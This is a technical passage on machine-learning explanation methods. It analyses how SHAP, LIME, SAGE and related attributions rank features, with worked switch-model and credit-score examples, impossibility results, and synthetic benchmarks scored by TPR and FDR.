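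With more features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues split the SHAP value into two parts, $\phi_i = A_i f - B_i f$. The first averages the value functions for sets that include feature $i$, and the second averages those for sets without it. $B_i f$ cannot depend on $x_i$, so if the two parts are equal, $A_i f$ cannot depend on it either. The difficult step is to show that $A_i$ is reversible, which implies that $f$ cannot depend on $x_i$. They prove this with Lie algebra, a branch of mathematics that studies operations whose order matters.

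In practice an average is rarely exactly zero. Theorem 11 covers small values, for a model with outputs between 0 and 1. If the mean absolute SHAP of feature $i$, computed entirely on $\mu^*$, is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function $g$ that ignores feature $i$ satisfies

$$\int \big(f(x) - g(x)\big)^2 \, d\mu^*(x) \le d^2 \varepsilon$$

In words, a model without the feature can imitate the original with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$.

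Applying this takes one extra step before the usual calculation:

1. Shuffle each column of the data matrix independently, so that each row combines values from unrelated samples.
2. Run SHAP on the shuffled matrix, using it both as the background distribution and as the set of samples to explain.
3. Average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over the shuffled rows.
4. Discard a feature only if this average is small enough for the bound to be useful.

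This procedure shuffles every column and does not measure error, unlike permutation importance. It also works with KernelSHAP, a popular algorithm that estimates SHAP values by weighted linear regression. Theorem 12 gives the same bound with $\varepsilon + \eta$ in place of $\varepsilon$, where $\eta$ measures how far the computed averages are from those KernelSHAP would reach with unlimited data. The bound holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly.

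In the grid example, shuffling a large dataset puts a quarter of the rows in the corners, where the SHAP value of feature 1 is +2 or −2. Its average absolute value rises from 0 to 0.5, level with feature 2. The analyst now keeps both, although only feature 1 is needed for the real data. The procedure can keep unneeded features because it also counts reliance on a feature for combinations that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer it as a repair for a common practice. They do not recommend it as a first choice for selecting features, since better methods exist.

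### What the bound leaves open

The factor $d^2$ makes the bound weak when there are many features. A constant prediction can approximate any model with outputs between 0 and 1 to within a mean squared error of ¼, so the theorem is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(4d^2)$. The average must therefore be less than 0.25% of the output range for 10 features, and less than about 0.01% for the 48 measurements in the physiological-age model. The proof in fact bounds the error by $d^2$ times the mean *squared* SHAP value, which is often much smaller than the mean absolute value, so an analyst can get a tighter guarantee by averaging the squares of the same SHAP values.

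The error in the theorem is an average over shuffled rows. If two features always match in the real data and have 100 equally common values, they will match in only one shuffled row in 100. A large error on realistic rows would barely affect the average.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about the ranking for a particular sample, even if the features are independent and shuffling changes nothing. Suppose a credit-risk score adds 3 points for income for half of the applicants and subtracts 3 for the other half, and does the same with 2 points for age. It also adds 50 points for a past bankruptcy, which one applicant in 100 has. As in the linear risk score, each SHAP value is the applicant's effect minus the average effect. For bankruptcy, this is +49.5 for the bankrupt applicant and −0.5 for the other 99, so the mean absolute value is 0.99. Bankruptcy therefore ranks last globally, behind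 income (3) and age (2).

If we rescale the score's 60-point range to run from 0 to 1, Theorem 11 guarantees that a model that doesn't use bankruptcy can achieve a mean squared error of at most 0.149. The best such model has an error of only 0.007. But it misses the bankrupt applicants' scores by 49.5 points, which is a squared error of 0.68. A feature can have a large effect on a few people even when the average is small, as with the 5% minority in the switch model.

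Exact SHAP values can misrank features even for the sample they were computed for. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) refers to classifiers published by Huang and Marques-Silva in which a feature with no influence on a prediction scores higher than the most influential feature.

### How the choice of aggregate changes the list

An analyst who summarises the same credit-score explanations differently may rank bankruptcy first. The last row of the table relies on the score being correct on average for every kind of applicant.

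| Aggregate | Income | Age | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 3 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95th percentile of absolute SHAP | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99.5th percentile of absolute SHAP | 3 | 2 | 49.5 |
| Maximum absolute SHAP | 3 | 2 | 49.5 |
| SAGE, squared error | 9 | 4 | 24.75 |

The zeros in the second row are expected. With observational SHAP, the expected prediction given any set of features averages to the overall mean, so every difference in the Shapley formula averages to zero, and so does each feature's SHAP value. The same is true of interventional SHAP if the features are independent. A signed mean is therefore useful mainly for a subgroup, such as the bankrupt applicants, for whom the SHAP value of bankruptcy averages +49.5.

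Ranking features by their maximum score reveals the rare effect, but the maximum depends on a single sample, so one faulty record can put a feature at the top of the ranking. A high percentile is more stable, but the analyst has to choose it without knowing how rare the important cases are. Here the 95th percentile does not show the effect of bankruptcy at all.

The order can also change in a model fitted to real data. InterpretML's *Group Importances*, a documentation page for a package of interpretable models, lists two scores for each feature in a model of diabetes progression. Sex ranks fourth of the ten features by average absolute contribution, but seventh by the difference between a feature's highest and lowest contributions. Three blood measurements overtake it on the second score because they have smaller effects on typical patients but much larger extremes.

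SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, changes what the score measures as well as how to average it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley formula to the reduction in the model's loss:

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

Here $f_S(X_S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction. The result equals the plain average of SHAP values computed for each sample's loss instead of its prediction, so a feature's gains on some samples can offset its harm on others.

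Like permutation importance, SAGE measures a feature's effect on accuracy. In the credit score example, if bankruptcy really raises risk by 50 points, its SAGE value is +24.75. If bankruptcy has no bearing on the outcome and the model learned the effect by mistake, its SAGE value is −24.75. The model's SHAP values are the same in both cases.

To test SAGE, Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of features for each of five datasets and correlated each model's performance with the total importance of its features. SAGE was the best or nearly the best method on every dataset, with correlations from 0.49 on images of handwritten digits to 0.99 on bank marketing data. They did not include mean absolute SHAP in this comparison, so the results do not show whether SAGE tracks performance better than mean absolute SHAP does. SAGE also needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer model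 evaluations than averaging the loss explanations of individual samples.

A positive SAGE value doesn't prove that the model uses a feature. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that a feature can receive credit just because it is correlated with an important one, which makes the list of "important" features unmanageably long. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it desirable in some cases. Their practical algorithm largely avoids it by drawing missing features independently of the known ones, but as a result it evaluates the model on inputs outside the data, as interventional SHAP does.

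A positive Shapley share also does not prove that a feature is necessary. Zheng and Raskutti describe a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ directly influences the outcome. The Shapley shares are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, but anyone who knows $X_3$ can ignore the other two. Zheng and Raskutti replace the average over subsets with the minimum, which gives 0, 0 and 1. The minimum identifies the necessary features, provided that a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. Two features that are informative only in combination violate this condition, and the minimum would wrongly discard both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats using a global Shapley score to select features as a separate modelling decision, which the Shapley axioms do not justify by themselves.

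### Averaged explanations against known importances

For most models, nobody knows the correct global ranking. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a glass-box model, whose workings anyone can read directly. The model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up one curve per feature and some terms for pairs of features. They used data from 442,067 respondents to a 2022 US health survey to predict who had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. The glass-box model was about as accurate as the nine other models they trained.

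Averaged post-hoc scores were compared with the glass-box model's own global importances using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the share in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$.

| Explainer | Model explained | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, 10,000 explanation samples | XGBoost | 0.884 | 94% |
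| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | Glass box | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | Glass box | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME, any number tested | Glass box | about 0.626 | 81% |

LIME also did poorly at identifying the strongest features. Its top ten and the true top ten had a Jaccard index of 0.45, which is the number of features the lists share divided by the number that appear in either. That corresponds to about six correct out of ten, though Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe it as missing roughly half of the strongest features.

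The TreeSHAP result is the hardest to interpret. TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, explained an XGBoost model rather than the glass-box model. The two models made very similar predictions but may rely on different features, so some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference between them. KernelSHAP explained the glass-box model itself, and it improved with more samples, which suggests that much of its initial error came from sampling. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* provides tests of whether the highest ranks are stable under sampling error.

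LIME also explained the glass-box model itself, so its low score cannot come from a difference between models. The score may be low because LIME defines importance differently. The average of its coefficients need not match the average size of a feature's contribution, however many samples the analyst uses. Even perfect SHAP values might not reproduce the glass-box list exactly, because SHAP divides the effect of a pair between its two features, while InterpretML, the package behind the glass-box model, scores each pair separately by default.

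The audit covers one survey and one glass-box model, and compares only global rankings. InterpretML's default global importance is an average absolute contribution, so an explainer with a perfect $\tau$ could still reproduce a ranking that is wrong for many respondents. The glass-box model gives exact contributions for each person, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues did not report how closely SHAP or LIME matched them.

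## Why instance-wise explainers can favour globally important features

SHAP and LIME score each sample separately, but this only partly avoids the errors of a single ranking for the whole dataset. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs whose values come partly or wholly from the rest of the population, and the model may behave quite differently on these inputs than on the sample itself. The sample's scores then partly reflect how the model behaves on the artificial inputs.

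### SHAP values in the switch model

The switch model, whose output is $X_1 + X_2$ on one side of a threshold in $X_6$ and $X_3 + X_4$ on the other, is simple enough to calculate this effect exactly. Let $p$ be the share of the population that uses $X_3 + X_4$, and take a sample that uses $X_1 + X_2$. The features are independent and average zero, so the two versions of SHAP agree. The value $v(S)$ of a set of known features depends on whether the set includes the switching feature:

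- If $S$ contains $X_6$, the formula is certain, and $v(S)$ is the sum of whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known.
- If $S$ lacks $X_6$, SHAP fills it in from the population. Then $v(S)$ is $(1-p)$ times the known part of $x_1 + x_2$, plus $p$ times the known part of $x_3 + x_4$.

The Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the features could become known, as in the example of fever and cough. $X_6$ comes before $X_1$ in half of these orders, and learning $x_1$ then adds $x_1$ to the expected output. In the other half it adds only $(1-p)x_1$. Learning $x_3$ adds nothing if $X_6$ is already known, and $p\,x_3$ if it is not. The averages are

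$$\phi_1 = \Big(1 - \frac p2\Big)x_1, \qquad \phi_3 = \frac p2\,x_3, \qquad \phi_6 = \frac p2\,(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

With an even split, an active feature gets $0.75\,x_1$ and an inactive one gets $0.25\,x_3$, although $x_3$ has no effect on this sample's output.

The sample $(0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.9,\ -0.8,\ \text{any},\ -0.5)$ has output $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$. The first row of the table gives its SHAP values. The other rows give the SHAP values of samples with the same active and inactive values when only 5% of the population uses $X_3 + X_4$. Each row adds up to 0.3.

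| Sample's group | Active, 0.2 | Active, 0.1 | Inactive, 0.9 | Inactive, −0.8 | $X_5$ | $X_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the population | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.225 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| The 5% minority | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.428 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.095 |
| The 95% majority | 0.195 | 0.098 | 0.023 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.005 |

In the first row, the two largest attributions go to features that the active formula ignores. In the minority, the absolute attributions of these two features add up to about five times those of the two active features. An active feature's weight there is only 0.525, while the majority's features get 0.475 each. An inactive feature's weight is half the population share of the formula that uses it, so the bias towards globally important features is strongest for minorities.

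I chose values that make the error conspicuous; most samples fare better.

With an even split, the top two of $X_1$ to $X_4$ by absolute SHAP value include 80% of the active features on average, compared with 50% for the global LOCO ranking. For the 5% minority, the top two by SHAP include 53% of the active features, while the global ranking includes none of them. Picking two of the four features at random would do almost as well as SHAP here.

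### What Theorem 2.1 covers

Amoukou and Brunel extend the result to models that apply a different linear formula in each of several box-shaped regions. Their Theorem 2.1 gives the SHAP value of every feature in such a model when the features are independent. For a feature $l$ that forms no region's boundary, it reduces to

$$\phi_l(x) = \big(x_l - \mathbb{E}[X_l]\big) \sum_k K_k(x)\, a_{l,k}$$

where $a_{l,k}$ is the feature's coefficient in region $k$. The weight $K_k(x)$ is the probability that a mixed input, with some values from the sample and the rest from the population, lands in region $k$, averaged over the possible sets of known features. The weights add up to one. SHAP therefore treats the feature as if it had a single coefficient, averaged over the sample's own region and all the others.

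When there are many switches, most of the weight can fall outside the sample's own region. Suppose $c$ independent switches each split the population in half, and every combination of sides has its own formula. The own region's weight is then $\frac{2}{c+1}\big(1 - 2^{-(c+1)}\big)$, which is 0.75 for one switch, 0.58 for two and 0.33 for five.

Amoukou and Brunel conclude that SHAP can assign importance to a feature that is both "locally irrelevant" and "globally irrelevant". They define a feature as globally important if it bounds at least one region, and in the switch model only $X_6$ does. By this definition $X_3$ is globally irrelevant, although half the population's outputs depend on it. The theorem is about features that the model uses in other regions. A feature that the model never uses has a coefficient of zero in every region and bounds none of them, so the formula gives it a SHAP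 value of exactly zero, as it does for $X_5$ in the table.

Amoukou and Brunel also apply their conclusion to neural networks with piecewise linear activations. The regions of such networks usually have slanted boundaries, which the theorem does not cover, but mixed inputs can cross these boundaries too.

### The width of LIME's neighbourhood

LIME's explanation of a single case depends on the whole dataset through the artificial samples it uses. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, explain that LIME draws these samples from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset, wherever the case lies. It accounts for closeness to the case only afterwards, when it weights the samples for its linear fit. The default kernel width, which controls how fast the weights fall with distance, is $0.75\sqrt{d}$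 for $d$ features. Laugel and colleagues argue that this procedure tends to hide locally influential features behind globally influential ones.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) points out that every weight approaches 1 as the kernel width grows, which makes the kernel redundant. If LIME uses the raw feature values, it then fits the same linear model for every case. In the switch model, the coefficient of $X_1$ is the weighted share of artificial samples that fall on the $X_1 + X_2$ side. With an unlimited width, this is the share of the population on that side.

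The next table compares the weights on active and inactive features. The LIME weights are for the case where many artificial samples are drawn from the data's own distribution, features keep their raw values, there is no penalty on complexity, and each sample is weighted by $e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $D$ is its distance from the case being explained, in standard deviations, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width.

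| Explainer | Even split, $x_6 = -0.5$: active / inactive | 5% minority, $x_6 = 0.95$: active / inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| SHAP | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.525 / 0.475 |
| LIME, default width | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.08 / 0.92 |
| LIME, unlimited width | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.95 |

For the minority sample, LIME at its default width gives an almost global explanation. It ranks both of the majority's features far above the two that determine the output. SHAP multiplies its weights by the sample's values, so the active features can rank highest.

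Laugel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a trained model. They fitted a random forest to data shaped like two interlocking half-moons and used LIME to explain its predictions at three points. The true boundary between the classes ran in different directions near the three points, but LIME's linear boundaries had similar slopes, close to that of the overall boundary. LIME also matched the forest less well in small neighbourhoods of the points than in large ones.

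They then tested two remedies on this dataset and four real ones: a narrower kernel, tuned for each dataset, and their own method, which finds the closest point where the predicted class changes and samples around it. The scores measure how well each linear model reproduced the black box's classes near the case, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower kernel | Sampling at the nearest boundary |
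|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The narrower kernel solved most of the problem on the half-moons but helped little on the real datasets. Where the samples were drawn mattered more than how they were weighted. However, the scores measure the fit of the boundary and do not directly show whether the features were ranked correctly.

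A narrow kernel also makes LIME less stable, because LIME still spreads its samples over the whole population and few of them keep much weight. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that all coefficients vanish when the width is very small, and that a coefficient's sign can change at intermediate widths. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that LIME's average coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's slopes, but also that changing one of LIME's parameters can make an important feature disappear. When Amoukou and Brunel halved the kernel width for a model of German credit data, 20% of the coefficients changed sign.

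*s-LIME* (2022) calls this conflict the locality-fidelity paradox. A smaller region should be easier to approximate with a linear model, yet LIME's explanations can get worse there. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends a large width, which avoids the unstable range but brings LIME closer to a single global fit.

Some of LIME's errors don't come from the population's other formulas. In one of Amoukou and Brunel's tests, LIME gave non-zero scores to two features whose coefficients were zero on both sides of the switch. Sampling error is the likely cause, because a linear fit would give such features a coefficient of zero if the features were independent and there were enough artificial samples.

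### When a distant group changes

If an explanation describes the model's behaviour around a case, changes to the model far from that case should not affect the explanation. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, tested this with simulated patients in three groups, A, B and C, and two physiological measurements. In the first dataset, the outcome was $X_1 + 0.2X_2$ for everybody. In the second, the formula changed only for group C. Gajewski and colleagues explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, whose formula had not changed.

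In the first dataset, SHAP gave both measurements positive attributions, with the larger one for $X_1$. In the second, $X_1$'s attribution rose and $X_2$'s became negative. A doctor would have concluded that the second measurement now lowered this patient's score, although nothing had changed for patients like this one. LIME's attributions were more consistent. Gajewski and colleagues repeated the test with the true formulas in place of trained neural networks and got much the same result, so the shift did not come from training errors.

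Their alternative, VARSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the expected output with the variance of the output under small random changes around the case. A feature scores highly if fixing it at the case's value removes much of this variance. Distant groups cannot affect the result as long as the changes stay small. VARSHAP's attributions for the patient in group A were also more consistent than SHAP's.

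An explainer that is local in this sense can still give everyone the same explanation. For a linear model, the size of a feature's VARSHAP score is its squared coefficient times the variance of the random changes, so everyone gets the same scores if that variance is the same for everyone. In the linear risk score based on age and earlier admissions, VARSHAP would rank admissions above age for every patient, in a ratio of 9 to 8. This correctly describes the model's sensitivity, but it does not show that age raised the score of a 60-year-old with no admissions.

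Gajewski and colleagues also ranked eight versions of the three methods on automatic metrics, using nine models of handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease. This table shows one version of each method, and lower ranks are better.

| Average rank | VARSHAP ($\sigma = 0.6$) | KernelSHAP (data sampling) | LIME (sparsity 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 3.39 | 3.74 | 5.51 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 2.75 | 2.13 | 6.38 |
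| Faithfulness estimate | 2.63 | 2.13 | 6.88 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 3.13 | 2.00 | 6.50 |
| Faithfulness correlation, "black" variant | 5.38 | 6.63 | 3.25 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate (stability) | 2.00 | 4.14 | 7.43 |
| Relative input stability | 5.86 | 5.43 | 2.71 |
| Sparseness | 2.22 | 4.11 | 7.11 |

VARSHAP leads overall mainly because its explanations are sparser and it does best on two of the three stability metrics. KernelSHAP leads on all three standard faithfulness metrics, including monotonicity correlation, although the paper's text describes VARSHAP as leading on that one. LIME leads on the "black" variants of those metrics and on relative input stability. The case study is therefore stronger evidence that SHAP depends on distant groups than the benchmark is that VARSHAP is the better method.

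### What an attribution reveals about nearby behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a model's behaviour far from a case can completely hide its behaviour near the case. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if it treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

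A model with one relevant feature is enough to see the argument. Suppose that a loan score depends only on income. The two properties force the attribution of income to be

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Whether the score rises, falls or stays flat near the applicant's income, the model's outputs for distant incomes can move the average up or down, which changes the attribution. The attribution can therefore be positive even if the score falls as income rises near the applicant's value, or zero even if the score is highly sensitive to income there.

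Theorem 3.3 turns this into a statement about tests. Suppose someone wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour near a case, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for reasonably large neural networks, then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of giving the right answer for models of each kind. Someone could do equally well by ignoring the attribution and guessing at random. By contrast, the gradient can show whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough.

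These results describe worst-case models, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved a feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then tried to predict both results from the attributions. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. This version of LIME drew its samples around the case itself, so its results do not apply to LIME's default sampling.

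Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and querying the model directly. For example, a user might ask whether the output changes by more than 1% when ten features each move by up to 5%. Assuming a limit on how steep the model can be, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

However, a local explanation is not necessarily informative. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with the set of models that a user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, as measured by how well the set can fit random labels, so ruling out a few models is not enough.

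| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions with bounded outputs | Functions whose slopes are bounded and change slowly |
| Gradient with a guarantee that it changes slowly nearby | | Differentiable functions with bounded slopes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth; functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid |

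A gradient describes a function only in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of a point, so a function that can change sharply may behave in any way outside it. SHAP uses much more of the function, but apart from the overall average, the SHAP values at a point depend only on outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with that point. The proof for deep trees shows that a deep enough tree can fit any finite sample of other points without changing its outputs at those inputs or the required average.

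In a sum of one-feature trees, SHAP correctly measures how far each feature's contribution at the case lies from that feature's average contribution. Günther and colleagues do not dispute this. Their result for these models means that the SHAP numbers do not narrow down what the model does elsewhere, which matters to an auditor but may not matter to a person who wants an account of one score.

### The case for using the whole population

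The best defence of SHAP is that the question it answers depends on the population. People often want to know why one thing happened instead of another. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that SHAP values can be read as answers to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where $\mathbb{E}(f(x))$ is the average output. Any explanation of a difference from the average has to use the population that produced the average. If a distant group changes, the average changes, and the correct explanation may change too.

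*The Explanation Game* (2019) treats the reference distribution, the set of cases with which the explanation compares the sample, as an explicit input that the user must choose rather than an implementation detail. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) likewise holds that different reference distributions are right for different questions.

The switch model supports the defence. An explainer can compare the sample with a person on the other side of the switch by changing that person's features to the sample's one at a time. If $X_3$ changes before $X_6$, the output changes, because the person is still on the side that uses $X_3$. So $X_3$ gets some credit for the change from that person's output to the sample's. If the explainer compares the sample only with people on the sample's own side, $X_3$ never affects the output and gets no credit.

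| Why is the output 0.3, compared with the average for... | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | $X_5$ | $X_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole population? | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.225 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| people with $X_6 \le 0$? | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| people with $X_6 > 0$? | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

All three rows are exact SHAP values for the same sample, and the first is the average of the other two. The second row lists exactly the active features. However, $X_6$ gets zero because every sample in the comparison group is on the same side of the switch, so the explanation no longer shows why this formula applied. The user also has to know about the switch to choose the group, and the switch may be what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

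The choice of reference group, or background, matters in practice too. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) compared four backgrounds for a model of house prices. A random sample, a set of cluster centres and the full training data gave very similar SHAP values. A background built to have the lowest price in the training data gave quite different values, nearly all positive. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing a background that fits the question, and favours similar cases with a different outcome because a user can more easily imagine reaching them.

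Sometimes nobody would ask the default question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* objects that there may be no case whose output equals the average. In the toy disease score, for example, every patient scores 0 or 80, so nobody scores the average of 20.

Much of the dispute is about what "local" should mean. SHAP is local in the sense that it explains one output. Its critics want an explanation that depends only on how the model behaves around the case. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, illustrate the difference with a model that returns $2x_2^2$ if $x_1 > 0$ and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. If both features follow a standard normal distribution and $x_2 = 2$, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 3.75 whenever $x_1$ is above zero and −3.75 whenever it is below, so a case barely over the threshold gets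 the same attribution as one far beyond it.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues expected the attribution to shrink as $x_1$ moves away from the threshold. That makes sense if the question is whether a small change in $x_1$ could alter the output. But a constant attribution is reasonable if the question is why the output is so far above average, since being above the threshold matters equally for both people.

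Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' method, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives more weight to background samples near the case. It becomes ordinary SHAP when the neighbourhood is very wide, and its values shrink to zero when the neighbourhood is very narrow. In between, the estimates can vary a lot where data are sparse. They present the method as a complement to SHAP and suggest plotting its values over a range of neighbourhood widths. In one of their examples, a case's output is above the population average but below that of every close neighbour. SHAP gives a positive value and Neighbourhood SHAP a negative one, and each is correct for its own comparison.

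Neither comparison directly identifies the features in the formula that produced the output. For the sample with an output of 0.3, the formula uses $X_1$ and $X_2$, and it applies because of the value of $X_6$. Someone who picks the two features with the largest SHAP values will name $X_3$ and $X_4$ instead, even though the SHAP values correctly explain how the output differs from the population's average.

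## Synthetic tests where the right features are known for each sample

To measure how often an explainer names the wrong features for a sample, researchers need to know the right ones. They therefore generate data from a formula in which one feature determines which others are used, then compare the explainer's list with the true list for each sample. They can also calculate in advance the error rate of a method that returns the same list for every sample.

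### Data whose relevant features change

Chen and colleagues built such a dataset in 2018 to test L2X ("Learning to Explain"), their method of instance-wise feature selection. Each sample has ten features. The first is drawn with equal probability from one of two bell curves, centred at 3 and −3. If it comes from one curve, the label depends on the squares of features 2 to 5, and if it comes from the other, the label depends on a sum of nonlinear functions of features 6 to 9. Each sample therefore has five relevant features, the first and the four used for its label.

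Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on these data and explained it with six methods. For each of 10,000 samples, they recorded the median rank that each method gave to the five relevant features. A perfect explainer scores 3, and L2X came closest. However, an explainer could also score 3 on every sample while missing the switching feature each time. If it ranks the four active features first and the switching feature last, the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the median is still 3.

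Many later papers use six datasets from Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, which introduced another instance-wise selector. Each sample has eleven independent features drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$. Peng, Fang and Li (2023), in *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking*, give three formulas for $\gamma$:

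- A: $x_1 x_2$
- B: $x_3^2 + x_4^2 + x_5^2 + x_6^2 - 4$
- C: $-10\sin(2x_7) + 2|x_8| + x_9 + e^{-x_{10}}$

Syn1, Syn2 and Syn3 use A, B and C respectively for every sample. In the other three datasets, $x_{11}$ is a switching feature. Syn4 switches between A and B:

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1+\exp(x_1 x_2)} & \text{if } x_{11} < 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{1+\exp(x_3^2+x_4^2+x_5^2+x_6^2-4)} & \text{if } x_{11} \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

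Syn5 switches between A and C in the same way, and Syn6 between B and C.

### Scoring a list of features

Suppose that $R$ is the set of features relevant to a sample and $S$ is the set that a method selects for it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of relevant features that the method finds, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of its selection that is irrelevant:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \mathrm{FDR} = \frac{|S \setminus R|}{|S|}$$

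Researchers calculate both for each sample and average them over a test set.

In Syn4, the relevant features are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_{11}$ when $x_{11}$ is negative, which is the case for half of the samples, and $x_3$ to $x_6$ and $x_{11}$ otherwise. A perfect global selector picks all seven features that are relevant to any sample and omits the other four. Its TPR is 100% because it finds every relevant feature of every sample. But four of its seven features are irrelevant when $x_{11}$ is negative and two are irrelevant otherwise, so its FDR is 4/7 for one half and 2/7 for the other, or 43% on average.

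The same arithmetic gives the scores of other simple selectors.

| Selection on Syn4 | TPR | FDR |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the relevant features of each sample | 100% | 0% |
| The seven globally relevant features, for everyone | 100% | 43% |
| All eleven features, for everyone | 100% | 64% |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_{11}$, for everyone | 60% | 33% |
| The active features of each sample, never $x_{11}$ | 73% | 0% |

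A high TPR alone is not evidence that a method adapts to the sample. Peng and colleagues tested their own selector on a version of Syn4 with 89 extra noise features, and it averaged a TPR of 94.5% and an FDR of 40.3%, almost the same as the perfect global selector. A low FDR can also mislead. The selector in the last row of the table never selects $x_{11}$, which matters for every sample, yet its FDR of zero makes it look cautious and accurate.

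### What happens when the features switch

Peng and colleagues reprint Yoon and colleagues' results for a range of methods. The clearest comparison is between Syn2 and Syn3, which each apply one formula to every sample, and Syn6, which switches between those two formulas.

| TPR | Syn2 (B for everyone) | Syn3 (C for everyone) | Syn6 (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-based global ranking | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
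| LIME | 100.0% | 98.1% | 50.5% |
| SHAP | 93.3% | 90.9% | 71.2% |
| L2X | 100.0% | 69.4% | 83.3% |
| INVASE | 100.0% | 92.0% | 90.1% |

Every sample in Syn6 has five relevant features. A method that selects $x_{11}$ and the same four of the eight active features for every sample would find an average of three of the five, or 60%, because each of those four is relevant for half of the samples. The tree-based ranking scored exactly 60%. A constant list of five active features without $x_{11}$ would score 50%, which is close to LIME's result. LIME's selections may still have varied from sample to sample, but they matched the relevant features no better than a constant list would. SHAP did better than either constant list, although its TPR was about 20 percentage points lower than on Syn2 and Syn3.

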